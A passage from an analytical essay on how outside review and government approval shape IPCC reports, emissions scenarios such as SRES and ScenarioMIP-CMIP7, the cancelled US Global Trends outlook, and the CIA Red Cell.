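Crippa and Bayer suggest that career incentives, rather than government pressure, explain the pattern. It was strong for academics, but weak and statistically uncertain for authors employed by ministries, companies or other international organisations, who would be easier to pressure. An academic who helps get their home government's priorities into the report may benefit later, when that government appoints advisers or funds research. In their survey of 225 past IPCC authors, two thirds said that the reports influence national research strategies and funding.

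There is a less suspicious explanation. If Britain is unusually strong in research on energy demand, British academics will be well represented on that chapter, and British officials, who can consult the same researchers, will send better comments on that subject than on others. The model allows for Britain's comments being good in general, but not for their being especially good on the subjects that British authors write about. Checking the comments' length, readability and technical vocabulary did not alter Crippa and Bayer's result, but none of these measures shows whether a comment was right.

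In their own experiment, late in 2025, they showed IPCC authors six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment. One comment suggested replacing "dominant driver" with "primary driver" in a sentence on human influence. They attributed a random half of the comments to the government of the country where the respondent worked and the rest to another government, without changing the wording. If authors favour comments because they come from their home government, its name alone should have made them more willing to change the text.

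The 167 authors in the analysis were about five percentage points less likely to accept a comment from their own government, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Authors who were not researchers were nearly 20 points less likely to accept such a comment, but there were only 19 of them.

Crippa and Bayer offer two plausible reasons for the conflict with their main result, and acknowledge that they arrived at these after seeing the data. Real IPCC authors can justify accepting a comment by pointing to the full report, which respondents did not have. They also decide as a team, whereas each respondent in the experiment decided alone and might have tried especially hard to look impartial. But the null result would also be expected if British comments do well on British authors' subjects because they are better comments, since the experiment removed any difference in quality. The experiment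 had too few respondents to detect a modest effect, so its results cannot show which explanation is right. Comments from an author's own country do seem to fare somewhat better, but it is unclear how much of that is favouritism.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The best-known failure of IPCC review involved three comments on one paragraph. The chapter on Asia in the 2007 impacts volume said the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The next sentence said their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The source was a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article. The date was wrong by centuries and may have begun as a misreading of 2350 in an older document.

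Reviewers questioned the claim in the second-order draft. David Saltz, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, noted that glaciers which had disappeared could not also cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors replied that they had missed clarifying this. Japan's government asked how certain the claim was and objected to the loose use of "will". The authors answered that they had made appropriate revisions. Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west of the region, and cited research suggesting that some were growing. The authors replied that they had not been able to obtain the papers and would consider them for the final version. The published chapter kept the date and the contradiction Saltz had identified.

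Saltz found a contradiction, Japan a missing statement of confidence and Fowler an exception, though none of the three reviewers said that 2035 was impossible. Following up any of these comments would have sent the authors back to the source, which was too weak to support the sentence. The authors acknowledged the comments in their replies, and even promised action, but still overlooked them.

India's environment ministry publicly challenged the claim in November 2009, when it released a paper by the geologist V. K. Raina. Accounts conflict on whether the Indian government had also objected during the review. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the paragraph relied on poorly substantiated estimates and that its authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence.

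### What the InterAcademy Council recommended

The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that IPCC authors had not adequately considered some of the comments on the glacier paragraph in the Asia chapter. It recommended that review editors make full use of their existing authority.

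The Council also wanted review editors to summarize the most important issues soon after the comments arrived. Authors would answer those issues in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and not reply to editorial ones.

The IPCC partly adopted the advice on review editors and has since given them more guidance on their role, though some respondents to the 2022 survey wanted them to be more accountable. In 2011 the IPCC also adopted a procedure for handling errors reported after publication. It did not adopt the graded replies, and a decade later Chapter 4 authors were still writing a reply to a comment about stray colons.

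Graded replies might not have caught the glacier error. They would have given authors more time for serious comments, but someone would first have had to recognise which comments were serious. Saltz's comment was a short remark about two inconsistent numbers, and a review editor working through thousands of entries could easily have filed it as editorial.

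## How did review change the IPCC's emissions scenarios?

The glacier reviewers disputed one paragraph in one report, but criticism of a whole set of scenarios takes longer to trace because the answer may come years later in a different document. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) is a good case to follow. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a government review, reconstructs the 2000 report's history from the minutes of the writing team's meetings.

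### The attacks on the 1992 scenarios

In 1992 the IPCC published six emissions scenarios, labelled IS92a to IS92f. They were the first global scenarios to cover the full range of greenhouse gases. Climate modellers mostly used IS92a, a mid-range scenario.

In 1995 Joseph Alcamo and colleagues wrote that the IPCC's IS92 scenarios disagreed with other published work on how much energy and carbon each region would use per unit of output. They added that the scenarios left out the collapse of the Soviet Union and new limits on sulphur pollution, relied on a single model, and were useful only as inputs to climate models. The IPCC had asked for this evaluation, according to *Scenarios*, Cointe's 2022 history of the IPCC's scenario sets. Jyoti Parikh, an Indian energy researcher, had already objected in 1992 that IS92a assumed a widening gap between emissions per person in rich and poor regions,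 which she said favoured countries that were already rich.

Both criticisms shaped the replacement scenarios. In 1996 governments asked for scenarios that treated sulphur better, drew on more than one model and could be used for more than climate modelling. They also wanted the process to be open to any group with relevant expertise. The written mandate did not mention the gap between rich and poor, but the team understood that the new scenarios should show poorer regions catching up. The new set did so, reversing the premise Parikh had challenged.

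According to the IPCC, the team that wrote the new scenarios included lead authors from the 1995 evaluation of the old ones.

### Four storylines, and numbers that hardly moved

The writing team started in January 1997 and grew to more than 50 people from 18 countries, including six modelling groups. It did not adopt an official model. It advertised for contributions in scientific journals and collected published scenarios in a public database. By mid-1998 the database held more than 400 scenarios, but many lacked documentation or made inconsistent assumptions, and few covered sulphur or land use. The team therefore built its own scenarios largely without the published ones.

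At a workshop in April 1997, participants chose two uncertainties to explore. One was whether the world would mainly pursue prosperity (A) or balance it with the environment (B). The other was whether economies and institutions would become more global (1) or more regional (2). Combining them gave four storylines, and in autumn 1997 the team asked modellers to turn each into numbers that matched set targets for 2100 to within 10 per cent:

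| Storyline | The world in brief | Population, billions | World output, $ trillion | Energy use, exajoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Fast growth, poor regions catch up quickly | 7.1 | 530 | about 1,700 |
| A2 | Divided regions, slower growth and innovation | 15.1 | 250 | 870 |
| B1 | Global cooperation, very efficient energy use | 7.1 | 340 | 770 |
| B2 | Regional solutions, moderate change | 10.4 | 235 | 950 |

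In April 1998 the team picked one model's version of each storyline as the "marker scenario", the reference that other groups would try to reproduce. The team posted the markers online that June and took comments and submissions until January 1999.

The IPCC says the team used these submissions to revise the markers and add alternatives. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program says the early targets changed only slightly, even after the team found significant problems with them. Both accounts can be true, because modellers could add variants without changing the core numbers. In A1, for example, they varied only energy resources and technology, producing coal-heavy, gas-heavy and non-fossil versions with very different emissions. Of the 40 scenarios in the final report, 26 reproduced a marker. Most of the other 14 did not because a modelling team wanted to explore other assumptions.

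The timetable probably did the most to protect the targets from change. Climate modellers needed emissions data for the IPCC's next assessment, so the team gave them the preliminary markers while the open review was still running. Other groups were also adjusting their models to reproduce the same figures. Changing a population total at a reviewer's request in December 1998 would have undone months of work by people outside the team.

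### The late changes

| When | What prompted the decision | What the team or governments did | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1998 | Climate modellers asked for a central, a high and a stabilisation scenario | Offered the four markers and called none of them central | Structure (request refused) |
| 1998 | The United Nations cut its projections of fertility | Kept the old population figures | Numbers (no change) |
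| October 1998 | Several B variants included explicit climate policy | Dropped them, including one that stabilised greenhouse gases | Structure |
| Late in the project | Members could not agree on names for the storylines | Kept only letters and numbers | Wording |
| March 2000 | Saudi Arabia asked for one fossil-heavy version of A1 instead of two | Merged the coal and gas versions into A1FI, for "fossil-intensive" | Structure |

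The modellers dropped the policy variants because their mandate, set by governments, excluded new climate policies. They nearly dropped B1 as well, since it assumed many environmental measures, but kept it because none of these explicitly limited greenhouse gases.

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program does not explain the population figures or name a reviewer who asked for an update, so the case does not fit cleanly under "rejected" or "overlooked." Its footnote refers to minutes from September 1997, so the team may have known a revision was coming before it fixed the targets.

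Governments decided on A1FI at the Kathmandu session where they approved the summary. In a footnote, the IPCC explains that the session combined the coal-heavy and gas-heavy groups and chose two more illustrative scenarios, one for A1FI and one for the non-fossil version, to help modellers and policymakers. The footnote does not mention Saudi Arabia. The coal-heavy future lost its own category, and the new A1FI scenario was the gas-heavy version with revised methane figures and some added gases. Whatever the Saudi delegation wanted, the change did not simply weaken the document, because it also gave a fossil-heavy future an official illustrative scenario, which it had lacked when there were only four markers.

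Dropping the scenarios' names may have done more harm than a change of wording usually does. In *The evolution of the IPCC's emissions scenarios*, Girod, Wiek and colleagues (2009) argue that the missing titles, the awkward classification and the large number of baseline scenarios made the set less useful. They attribute these weaknesses partly to concessions to the intergovernmental process.

### Complaints after publication

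The writing team had decided at the outset not to say how likely any scenario was. Critics, including the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, replied that the team must have made such judgements when it chose and checked its numbers, and that if it kept them private, less informed people would supply their own. Other researchers later did so, either treating every emissions level in the range as equally likely or judging likelihood by how many of the 40 scenarios fell in each part of it.

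The IPCC scenario authors answered calls for probabilities by saying that a scenario's probability requires a joint probability for all its driving forces. Five forces at four levels each would give 1,024 combinations to weigh, and they thought any figures would be spurious. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program found merit on both sides. Asking for the probability of "an A1 world" makes little sense, but it does make sense to ask how likely emissions are to exceed a given level, and most users treated the scenarios as emissions projections.

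The most publicised complaint was about how the models compared countries' incomes. All but one used market exchange rates, which make poor countries look poorer than they are because prices there are lower. The economists Ian Castles and David Henderson argued, first in letters to the IPCC's chair and then in articles, that this exaggerated future growth in poor countries and therefore future emissions.

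Measuring incomes at market exchange rates does overstate how much a poor country's income grows as it catches up, but it does not follow that emissions are overstated too. Suppose a person in a rich country earns $30,000 and uses 180 gigajoules of energy a year, while a person in a poor country uses 20 gigajoules and earns $1,000 at market rates, or $3,000 after allowing for lower prices. If the poor country catches up fully, its income rises 30-fold by the first measure and 10-fold by the second. But energy use per dollar falls by 70 per cent by the first measure and by only 10 per cent by the second, so energy use rises ninefold either way. The two effects will not cancel exactly in real models, but several studies found that the remaining error in emissions was probably small. Modellers nevertheless used purchasing power for the economic projections in the next generation of scenarios.

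The U.S. Climate Change Science Program was more worried about convergence. Every scenario in the 2000 set assumed that incomes in poor and rich regions would move closer together to some degree, so none explored a future in which some poor regions failed to develop. The writers had made this assumption to answer Parikh's criticism of an earlier premise.

Of these criticisms, only the complaints about usefulness are known to have come from outside the team before publication. At a meeting in September 1997, the team heard that climate modellers wanted separate figures for each major gas and detailed maps of sulphur emissions, ideally broken down by chimney height. The team supplied both, but its models limited the detail. The minutes show that the team discussed probabilities in April 1998 and March 1999, but not whether an outsider had pressed the matter. The exchange-rate dispute appears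 only after publication.

### The highest scenario

In 2006 the IPCC stopped producing scenarios and left the work to researchers, who founded the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) to coordinate it. According to Cointe, two of its three founders had helped write the 2000 report.

The next generations of scenarios included a very high one, called RCP8.5 and later SSP5-8.5. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the climate system would absorb in 2100. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) and Hausfather and Peters (2020) argued that such high emissions were implausible. IPCC authors nevertheless refused Jim O'Brien's requests to drop the scenario from the 2021 volume, because they did not assess how likely the scenarios were.

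The design for the next round of climate model runs no longer includes SSP5-8.5. Detlef van Vuuren, Brian O'Neill and 42 co-authors wrote the design for ScenarioMIP, the part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) that chooses which emissions scenarios modelling centres around the world will run. In the final version, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), they write that the emissions levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policy and recent emissions, as well as the 2020 paper.

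The phrase "have become" implies that the scenario was defensible when earlier designers chose it and that later events made it less so. Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of the scenario, argues that researchers kept using an implausible future for over a decade, and in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* (2026) he calls its retirement overdue. The critics' papers and the falling price of renewables were both reasons to drop the scenario, so the new design cannot show which of them led to the change.

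Although the highest scenario is now lower, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than the central estimates suggest, according to the IAMC's short explainer *Scenarios for CMIP7*. The lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

### The public review of the new design

The ScenarioMIP team shared its first ideas in webinars in September 2023. It sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people late that year, and opened another to all scientists and users in May 2024. It then submitted the paper to a journal that publishes reviews and replies. Two referees and eleven other researchers or groups commented on that draft, also titled *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, in February and March 2025. The authors posted detailed replies in January 2026, by which time the modelling teams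 had nearly finished producing the scenarios.

Review led the authors to add a seventh scenario. Massimo Tavoni, a climate economist, pointed to the growing political backlash against climate policy and asked for a scenario in which emissions stay high until after mid-century and then fall rapidly to zero. Roberto Schaeffer, an energy economist in Rio de Janeiro, supported him. The authors credited the suggestion. The scenario was relatively easy to add because it follows roughly the same path as the existing High scenario for its first few decades.

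Reviewers also objected to the draft's use of simple stylised curves instead of modelled emissions after 2100. Nathan Gillett, a climate scientist, noted that one curve required removing about 6,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly 150 years of emissions at today's rate. David Huard, whose office supplies climate projections to planners, asked how anyone could defend a risk analysis based on such curves to a company's board. The authors dropped the most extreme curve and smoothed the others, but kept the stylised approach. Several reviewers wanted the models themselves to run beyond 2100. The authors agreed that this was desirable but said they lacked population and economic data for those years, and the time to produce them.

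The argument over probabilities had barely changed since 2001. Gillett asked the authors to discuss the growing literature assigning probabilities to future emissions. Huard quoted a paper Schneider co-wrote in 2000, which urged experts to give their best estimates instead of leaving the job to less expert users. The authors added a paragraph on this literature and wrote that their highest and lowest scenarios were probably less likely than those in between. They still refused to give numerical probabilities because researchers did not agree on a method.

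The authors handled objections about fairness similarly. Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman argued that each scenario's land-use pattern already contains assumptions about incomes, food and trade in poorer countries, and asked for several land-use patterns to combine with each emissions path. The authors refused, saying that comparisons across climate models had found no robust effect from such differences and that other researchers could explore fairer pathways. Anjali Sharma pointed out that the draft used this evidence to justify excluding equity but also called for more research because the evidence was limited. The authors saw no inconsistency in basing the design on the best current knowledge while asking for more research.

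That rejection was reasoned, but another reply to Kanitkar's group was weaker. The group had asked for a scenario that stabilises warming at 1.7 to 1.8°C. The authors replied that their Low scenario already covered this, although they expected it to end with warming "just below 2C".

Gillett asked only for a caveat that the models' assumptions, such as how heavily they discount the future, have consequences for equity, and the authors added it. They also softened the sentence that Kanitkar's group had criticized. The draft described climate models as "not very responsive" to assumptions about equity, while the final paper describes them as not "consistently responsive" when researchers compare many models. Jayaraman and Kanitkar (2025) continued their criticism in an October 2025 opinion piece in *IPCC*, arguing that the panel's scenarios project today's inequalities into the future. Parikh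 made much the same complaint in 1992.

The review record shows that outsiders could comment on the scenarios at several stages, contrary to Pielke's claim that the public had no opportunity to do so. Pielke's point about who makes the decisions is stronger. By his count, 21 of the 64 people behind the new design and its data had also co-written at least one founding paper of the two previous generations, so many of the people weighing outside comments had built the earlier scenarios.

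### The dispute over the models

Other critics object to integrated assessment models themselves. Cointe lists their main complaints, which are that the models are hard for outsiders to inspect, usually look for the cheapest path, and rarely consider futures without economic growth. Many of the models' low-warming scenarios also rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air with technologies that do not yet exist at scale.

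Robertson accused the working group of changing the rules. He or she says an IPCC official had invited critics to get their objections through peer review and promised that the panel would then assess them. Robertson published a critique in *WIREs Climate Change* in 2021 and reports learning of the change only afterwards. In a 2025 article, Robertson concluded that the 2022 report on cutting emissions fell short of the IPCC's own principles on transparency.

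The other side had replied in the same journal in 2021, when Jim Skea, then co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, and colleagues set out steps to make the models more transparent. According to Cointe, modellers now publish more of their code and documentation and keep a shared database of results. Modellers also argue that some of the models' limitations result from choices they can change. The two sides therefore agree on the direction of change but disagree about how far the IPCC has gone. Robertson's 2025 article tested the 2022 report against Skea's steps, though a test by someone outside the dispute would carry more weight.

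Nappo (2026), in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, gives a less personal explanation of why such objections get little response. To stay neutral on policy, the working group accepts any scenario that covers basic indicators and matches past data, and does not choose which futures researchers should model. An IPCC author who agrees that the collection lacks no-growth futures therefore has few ways to add them. Nappo thinks this neutrality makes the reports less useful to some policymakers, and leans towards reform.

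The disputed models' influence may already be declining. In *Past peak prominence*, Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) found that the models' contribution to the working group's reports peaked in the 2014 assessment. They also found that the summaries over-represented research using these models by 200 per cent compared with the full reports.

### Do premises change in the next edition?

If authors can't rebuild a scenario set under a deadline, criticism of its premises might take effect in the next one. The record supports this only in part:

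| Premise | When critics objected | What later scenario sets did |
|---|---|---|
| One model is enough | 1995 | Used six modelling groups in 2000 |
| Rich and poor regions drift apart | 1992 | Assumed convergence in 2000 |
| Emissions could follow the very highest path | 2017 and 2020 | Lowered the top scenario in 2026 |
| Scenarios need no probabilities | 2001 | Still gave none in 2026 |
| Climate damage does not slow the economy | By 2025 | Kept the assumption in 2026 |

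Review changed only premises that modellers already knew how to replace. They could recruit more groups, raise incomes in poor regions or lower an emissions path. They had no agreed method for assigning probabilities to scenarios, and they told a ScenarioMIP referee that methodological problems still prevented them from including climate damage. But the final paper now states explicitly that its scenarios are plausible only if one assumes no such damage.

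Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and all five are criticisms prominent enough for historians or reviewers to mention. Less prominent objections may have disappeared at every edition. In two of the three successes, the critics were also helped by other changes. Governments required several models in the 1996 mandate, and cheaper renewables made the highest scenario less plausible.

No reviewer got a premise changed in the edition under review. The closest case is Tavoni's seventh scenario, which changed the structure of the set but not its premises. Critics who want models that run beyond 2100 may have to wait until the 2030s, because the IPCC expects to complete its current assessment by late 2029.

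## What changes when the reviewer can stop the document?

The researchers who commented on the new emissions scenarios could only advise. When the ScenarioMIP authors disagreed, they gave a reason and kept their own version. If the reviewer's approval is required, however, text that the reviewer and authors cannot agree on does not appear. A disagreement can block a single sentence, as in the summaries that governments approve for the IPCC, or the whole document, as with the American intelligence outlook *Global Trends*.

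### How a sentence gets through

Governments send written comments on a draft Summary for Policymakers, and its authors revise it. Government delegates and authors then meet for about a week to go through the summary line by line, while the responsible authors judge whether each proposed change fits the full report.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens when delegations cannot agree. The chair can send a few unhappy delegations into a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the room or in a corridor. Larger disputes go to a contact group, a separate meeting with two government delegates as chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes once nobody asks to speak against it.

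Changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, so in practice delegates and authors can each block the other. If neither gives way, the panel can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or delete the passage. Governments dislike being named in such footnotes. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, recounts that in 1995 Saudi Arabia dropped its objection to a sentence when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

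Authors can make threats too. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report, which draws the three main volumes together. John Broome, a philosopher on the author team, later wrote that the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when authors threatened to resign. The two sides agreed on a text the next day.

The need for approval also shapes drafts before any delegate sees them. According to De Pryck, authors look for statements that would cross a government's "red line" and sometimes censor themselves. Comparing drafts cannot reveal statements that authors left out of every draft.

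### What approval does to the text

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the draft sent to governments with the approved version for all eight summaries in the 2007 and 2014 assessments. For the 2014 summary on impacts, they also had the version its authors revised after the written comments but before the approval session, so they could separate the changes made in the session from those made earlier.

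All eight summaries grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. The average 2014 summary went from 8,309 words to 10,518. Politically sensitive passages often grew most. One on the global economic cost of warming, which the press had covered after a leak, went from 113 words to 259.

Longer summaries were not always harder to read. An earlier study had concluded that approval often makes summaries less readable, using a formula based on the length of words and sentences. Mach and colleagues applied the same formula after removing references and the text of figures, and found that half of the summaries became easier to read. Most also linked their ideas more explicitly. But seven of the eight used more abstract wording than professionally edited reports of a similar type. *Defogging Climate Change Communication* suggests that repeated rounds of criticism push authors away from clear statements. It relies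 on one author's experience of writing for an IPCC chapter on health, whereas Mach and colleagues' comparison of drafts covers only the last round.

In the impacts summary, Mach and colleagues counted 886 revisions. The authors made 598 of them before the session and 288 during it. The researchers gave each revision up to two purposes:

| Purpose | Share before the session | Share during the session |
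|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Typographical | 8% | 4% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Fuller range of examples | 8% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |

Most revisions came before the session, partly because the authors had weeks to work through the written comments, whereas delegates could spend hours on one conclusion in the session. The delegates' requests also tended to add text. The session produced a third of the revisions but 46 per cent of the growth in length.

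Mach and colleagues infer that authors respond more fully to governments face to face than in writing. That is plausible, because authors in the session must explain or revise a sentence before it can pass, whereas they can decline written comments, as they did with most government comments on the 2022 summary. But three of the four researchers had helped to lead the impacts volume, and they labelled the purposes of changes that they or their colleagues had accepted. They could easily have labelled a delegate's attempt to protect a negotiating position as "policy relevance". They also examined the summary they knew best, from a session that ended in agreement.

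### The missing figures of 2014

The approval of the 2014 summary on cutting emissions went worse. The draft contained charts that grouped countries by region or income to show where emissions came from. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol had set targets only for developed countries, and a chart by income would draw attention to fast-growing middle-income countries that had no targets.

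The dispute had already appeared in the written comments. Hughes quotes one criticizing the draft for leaving out the role of Asian coal in rising emissions. China complained that the draft stressed recent emissions and neglected past emissions per person.

A contact group met for three days without agreeing, and the figures and related paragraphs were cut. Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten panels lost, while Hughes counts four figures. The countries that opposed the income groups said they worried that policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations. The section on international cooperation also shrank, from 677 words to 233.

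Several authors objected publicly. Some published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, and critics said the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped draft the section on cooperation, complained in a letter to the IPCC's leadership that government representatives had suppressed material that might weaken their negotiating positions. He later posted the letter online with the deleted text. When some commentators treated this as an attack on the IPCC as a whole, Stavins replied in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that his criticism concerned the effect of approval on that one section.

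Other participants defended the process. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the volume, wanted authors to keep producing summaries jointly with governments instead of trying to insulate the summaries from politics. In Inside Climate News's *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Chris Field, who co-chaired the group on impacts and co-wrote the 2016 study, called approval "a little jewel" because it let scientists test their explanations on governments.

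The two sides were partly describing different meetings. The 2014 mitigation summary and the 2007 impacts summary lost more than 30 words for every 100 added, while each of the other six lost fewer than 20. Tension in the room may have caused the deletions, or heavy rewriting before the session may have caused the tension.

Whether a passage survives depends on more than its topic. A box on the climate treaty's central objective survived the 2014 impacts session and grew by a third, but a similar box was cut from the synthesis report later that year. Mach and colleagues attribute such outcomes largely to the people chairing.

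The deletions did not change the chapters, so anyone could still find the analysis there. But one of Hughes's interviewees thought that only reviewers, peers and students read a whole chapter.

### A sentence about solar power

The research institute IISD sends reporters to IPCC meetings. Its *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) records the approval of the latest synthesis summary in Interlaken, Switzerland, in enough detail to follow individual sentences.

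Denmark, with support from Norway and Germany, asked to add that electricity from solar and wind was now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors proposed saying instead that keeping high-emission systems might cost more in some places and industries than replacing them with cleaner ones. India, with Brazil's support, objected that this wording favoured developed countries because it ignored the obstacles to such a change. Finland insisted that the message about cheap solar and wind was essential. The panel then approved the paragraph.

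The substitute names neither solar power nor fossil fuels, and it presents a statement about prices as only a possibility. The subject still made it into the summary. The authors agreed to Denmark's request that a paragraph on energy systems include wording on how affordable and available renewables were, although Saudi Arabia and South Africa opposed it.

Delegates also argued about scenarios. India suggested removing the worst-case scenario from a figure because it was unlikely, much as Jim O'Brien had argued as an individual reviewer. The approved summary still refers to that scenario. India and Saudi Arabia wanted to move a caveat from a footnote into the main text to make clear that the scenarios include no explicit assumptions about global equity. A contact group settled the wording of that passage.

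Governments could affect how the summary presented the scenarios, but the summary had to stay consistent with reports that were already finished. They could change more in 2000, when they merged two groups of scenarios into A1FI while approving the summary of the scenario report itself.

The meeting ended 49 hours late. By the last day no African delegates were in the room, and after Brazil's delegate left, South America had none either. Approval required everyone's consent, but in practice only delegates who were able to stay could withhold it. Those who remained informally agreed to change the text only where absolutely necessary, out of fairness to the absent.

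Even when sessions run on schedule, small delegations struggle because contact groups meet at the same time. Hughes found that 104 of the 177 countries attending at least one of five synthesis sessions were represented by a single delegate. In the sessions on the three main volumes of the latest assessment, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of recorded interventions.

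### *Global Trends*: many advisers, one approver

The US National Intelligence Council, which advises the Director of National Intelligence, began *Global Trends* in 1997. Each of the seven published editions looked about 15 to 20 years ahead. The director's office says the aim was to help a new administration prepare for several possible futures, not to predict one.

The National Intelligence Council sought outside views early in its Global Trends series, subtitling the edition that looked ahead to 2015 *A Dialogue About the Future With Nongovernment Experts*. The *GT2040 Acknowledgements* describe three years of research for *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021. The State Department hosted dozens of workshops, think tanks and consultancies wrote commissioned papers, and a team of regional specialists supplied five- and twenty-year outlooks. The council also consulted students, as well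 as foresight units in Singapore, Finland, Britain and elsewhere.

The acknowledgements list 26 of the people who commented on early drafts and outlines or supplied other critical material. At least seven of them also appear as workshop participants, workshop leaders or contributors of papers. These people may have been well informed, but they were partly reviewing a document they had helped to shape. The council did not publish the comments or its replies, so outsiders can't tell which criticisms it acted on.

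These outsiders could only advise, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) could stop publication. It did so when Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, closed the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the series. ODNI said the 2025 draft broke professional standards and had a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security ...".

ODNI's explanation combines two tests: whether the outlook followed sound methods and whether it fit the president's priorities. An outlook can pass either test and fail the other. In its fact sheet, ODNI does not identify any standard that the draft broke or any passage that broke one, or say that anyone asked the unit to correct the draft. The closure was part of a large cost-cutting reorganisation, but the fact sheet gives estimated savings for four other units and none for this one.

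SAN reports that former officials gave *The New York Times* a different account. They said the draft's findings on the threat of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

Two earlier events make the former officials' account more plausible. In March 2025 Gabbard's annual threat assessment left out climate change, which the director in Trump's first term had included, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025). In April Gabbard's chief of staff asked for "some rewriting" of a different council assessment that had contradicted the president's claim about a Venezuelan gang. The stated purpose, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), was to keep opponents from using the document against the director or the president.

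Neither event proves why the office ended *Global Trends*. Without the draft, outsiders cannot check whether its analysis was poor or its conclusions merely unwelcome. The gang assessment does show that the office could ask for wording changes when it wanted to keep a document.

### Why one power trims and the other cancels

IPCC approval mostly changes wording and sometimes removes passages, whereas the director ended the whole *Global Trends* series. This is partly because no single government can cancel an IPCC report, and governments that disagree strongly about the wording usually still want a report. The director can decide about *Global Trends* alone.

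IPCC authors also have more freedom than intelligence staff. They can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters and publish deleted material elsewhere, as they did in 2014. Intelligence staff write for the office that judges their work and are not free to publish its drafts. The 2025 edition had no separately accepted chapters to preserve its analysis if the summary failed.

Timing also made *Global Trends* vulnerable. Analysts prepared each edition largely under one administration for release early in the next, so a new director could receive a nearly finished document whose questions the new administration had not chosen. IPCC governments, by contrast, approve a report's outline years before they see its summary, and they comment on drafts in between. They can still reject a finding at the end, but they cannot easily claim that they had no part in planning the report.

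### What ownership is worth

Supporters of IPCC approval say its main benefit is ownership, because a government that has agreed to every sentence will find it harder to dispute those sentences in climate negotiations. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons for the reports' high standing among policymakers. Campaigners cite the approved summaries as evidence in court, and the international panel on biodiversity has adopted a similar procedure.

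Some of the harm from approval is visible in lost figures, cautious wording and exhausted delegates. Added length can also be a drawback. The 2022 summary on cutting emissions grew by about two thirds during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make its message harder to spread. Mach and colleagues, however, think added examples and explanations help policymakers. Both views can be right about different additions, so word count alone doesn't show whether the added text helped.

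Government approval also creates less ownership than its supporters sometimes suggest. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference.

A delegation's agreement also does not ensure that the rest of its country's political system understands the message. Britain has approved these summaries for decades, yet the 2025 study *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British members of parliament underestimate how soon global emissions must peak.

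## What do red cells and outside readers do to intelligence forecasts?

Few outsiders have as much power over an intelligence document as the Director of National Intelligence had over *Global Trends*. Agencies mostly use three kinds of critics, who can argue with a document but not block it. A red cell writes a separate alternative paper. A rival team studies the same evidence as the official authors and argues for a different conclusion. An outside reader comments on a draft.

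The best-documented cases concern National Intelligence Estimates, in which American intelligence agencies jointly judge questions such as how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in ten years. An agency that disagrees can add a dissent to the text.

### The CIA Red Cell

On 12 September 2001, the day after the 9/11 attacks, Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet decided to form a group of contrarians. He headed the CIA and nominally led the other intelligence agencies. According to an account excerpted on the blog Isegoria, White House officials were confident that more plots were under way, and Tenet's instruction began "Tell me things others don't". He also wanted the group to make senior officials uncomfortable. It started work the next morning as a semi-independent unit.

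Tenet hoped the Red Cell would help avoid another "failure of imagination", according to CyberWire's *The Red Cell*, the notes to a podcast with a former member. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes a small unit, mostly CIA analysts, with some colleagues from other agencies joining for a time. They began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects, challenging assumptions and inventing unlikely scenarios. They were outsiders only in that they did not write the assessments they challenged.

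Outsiders cannot read most of what the Red Cell writes, but a similar paper from the National Intelligence Council gives an idea of the form. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a "what if" exercise in which analysts from several agencies assumed that a damaging event had happened, then worked out what could have caused it, when it might come and who might be behind it. The analysts did not estimate how likely the event was.

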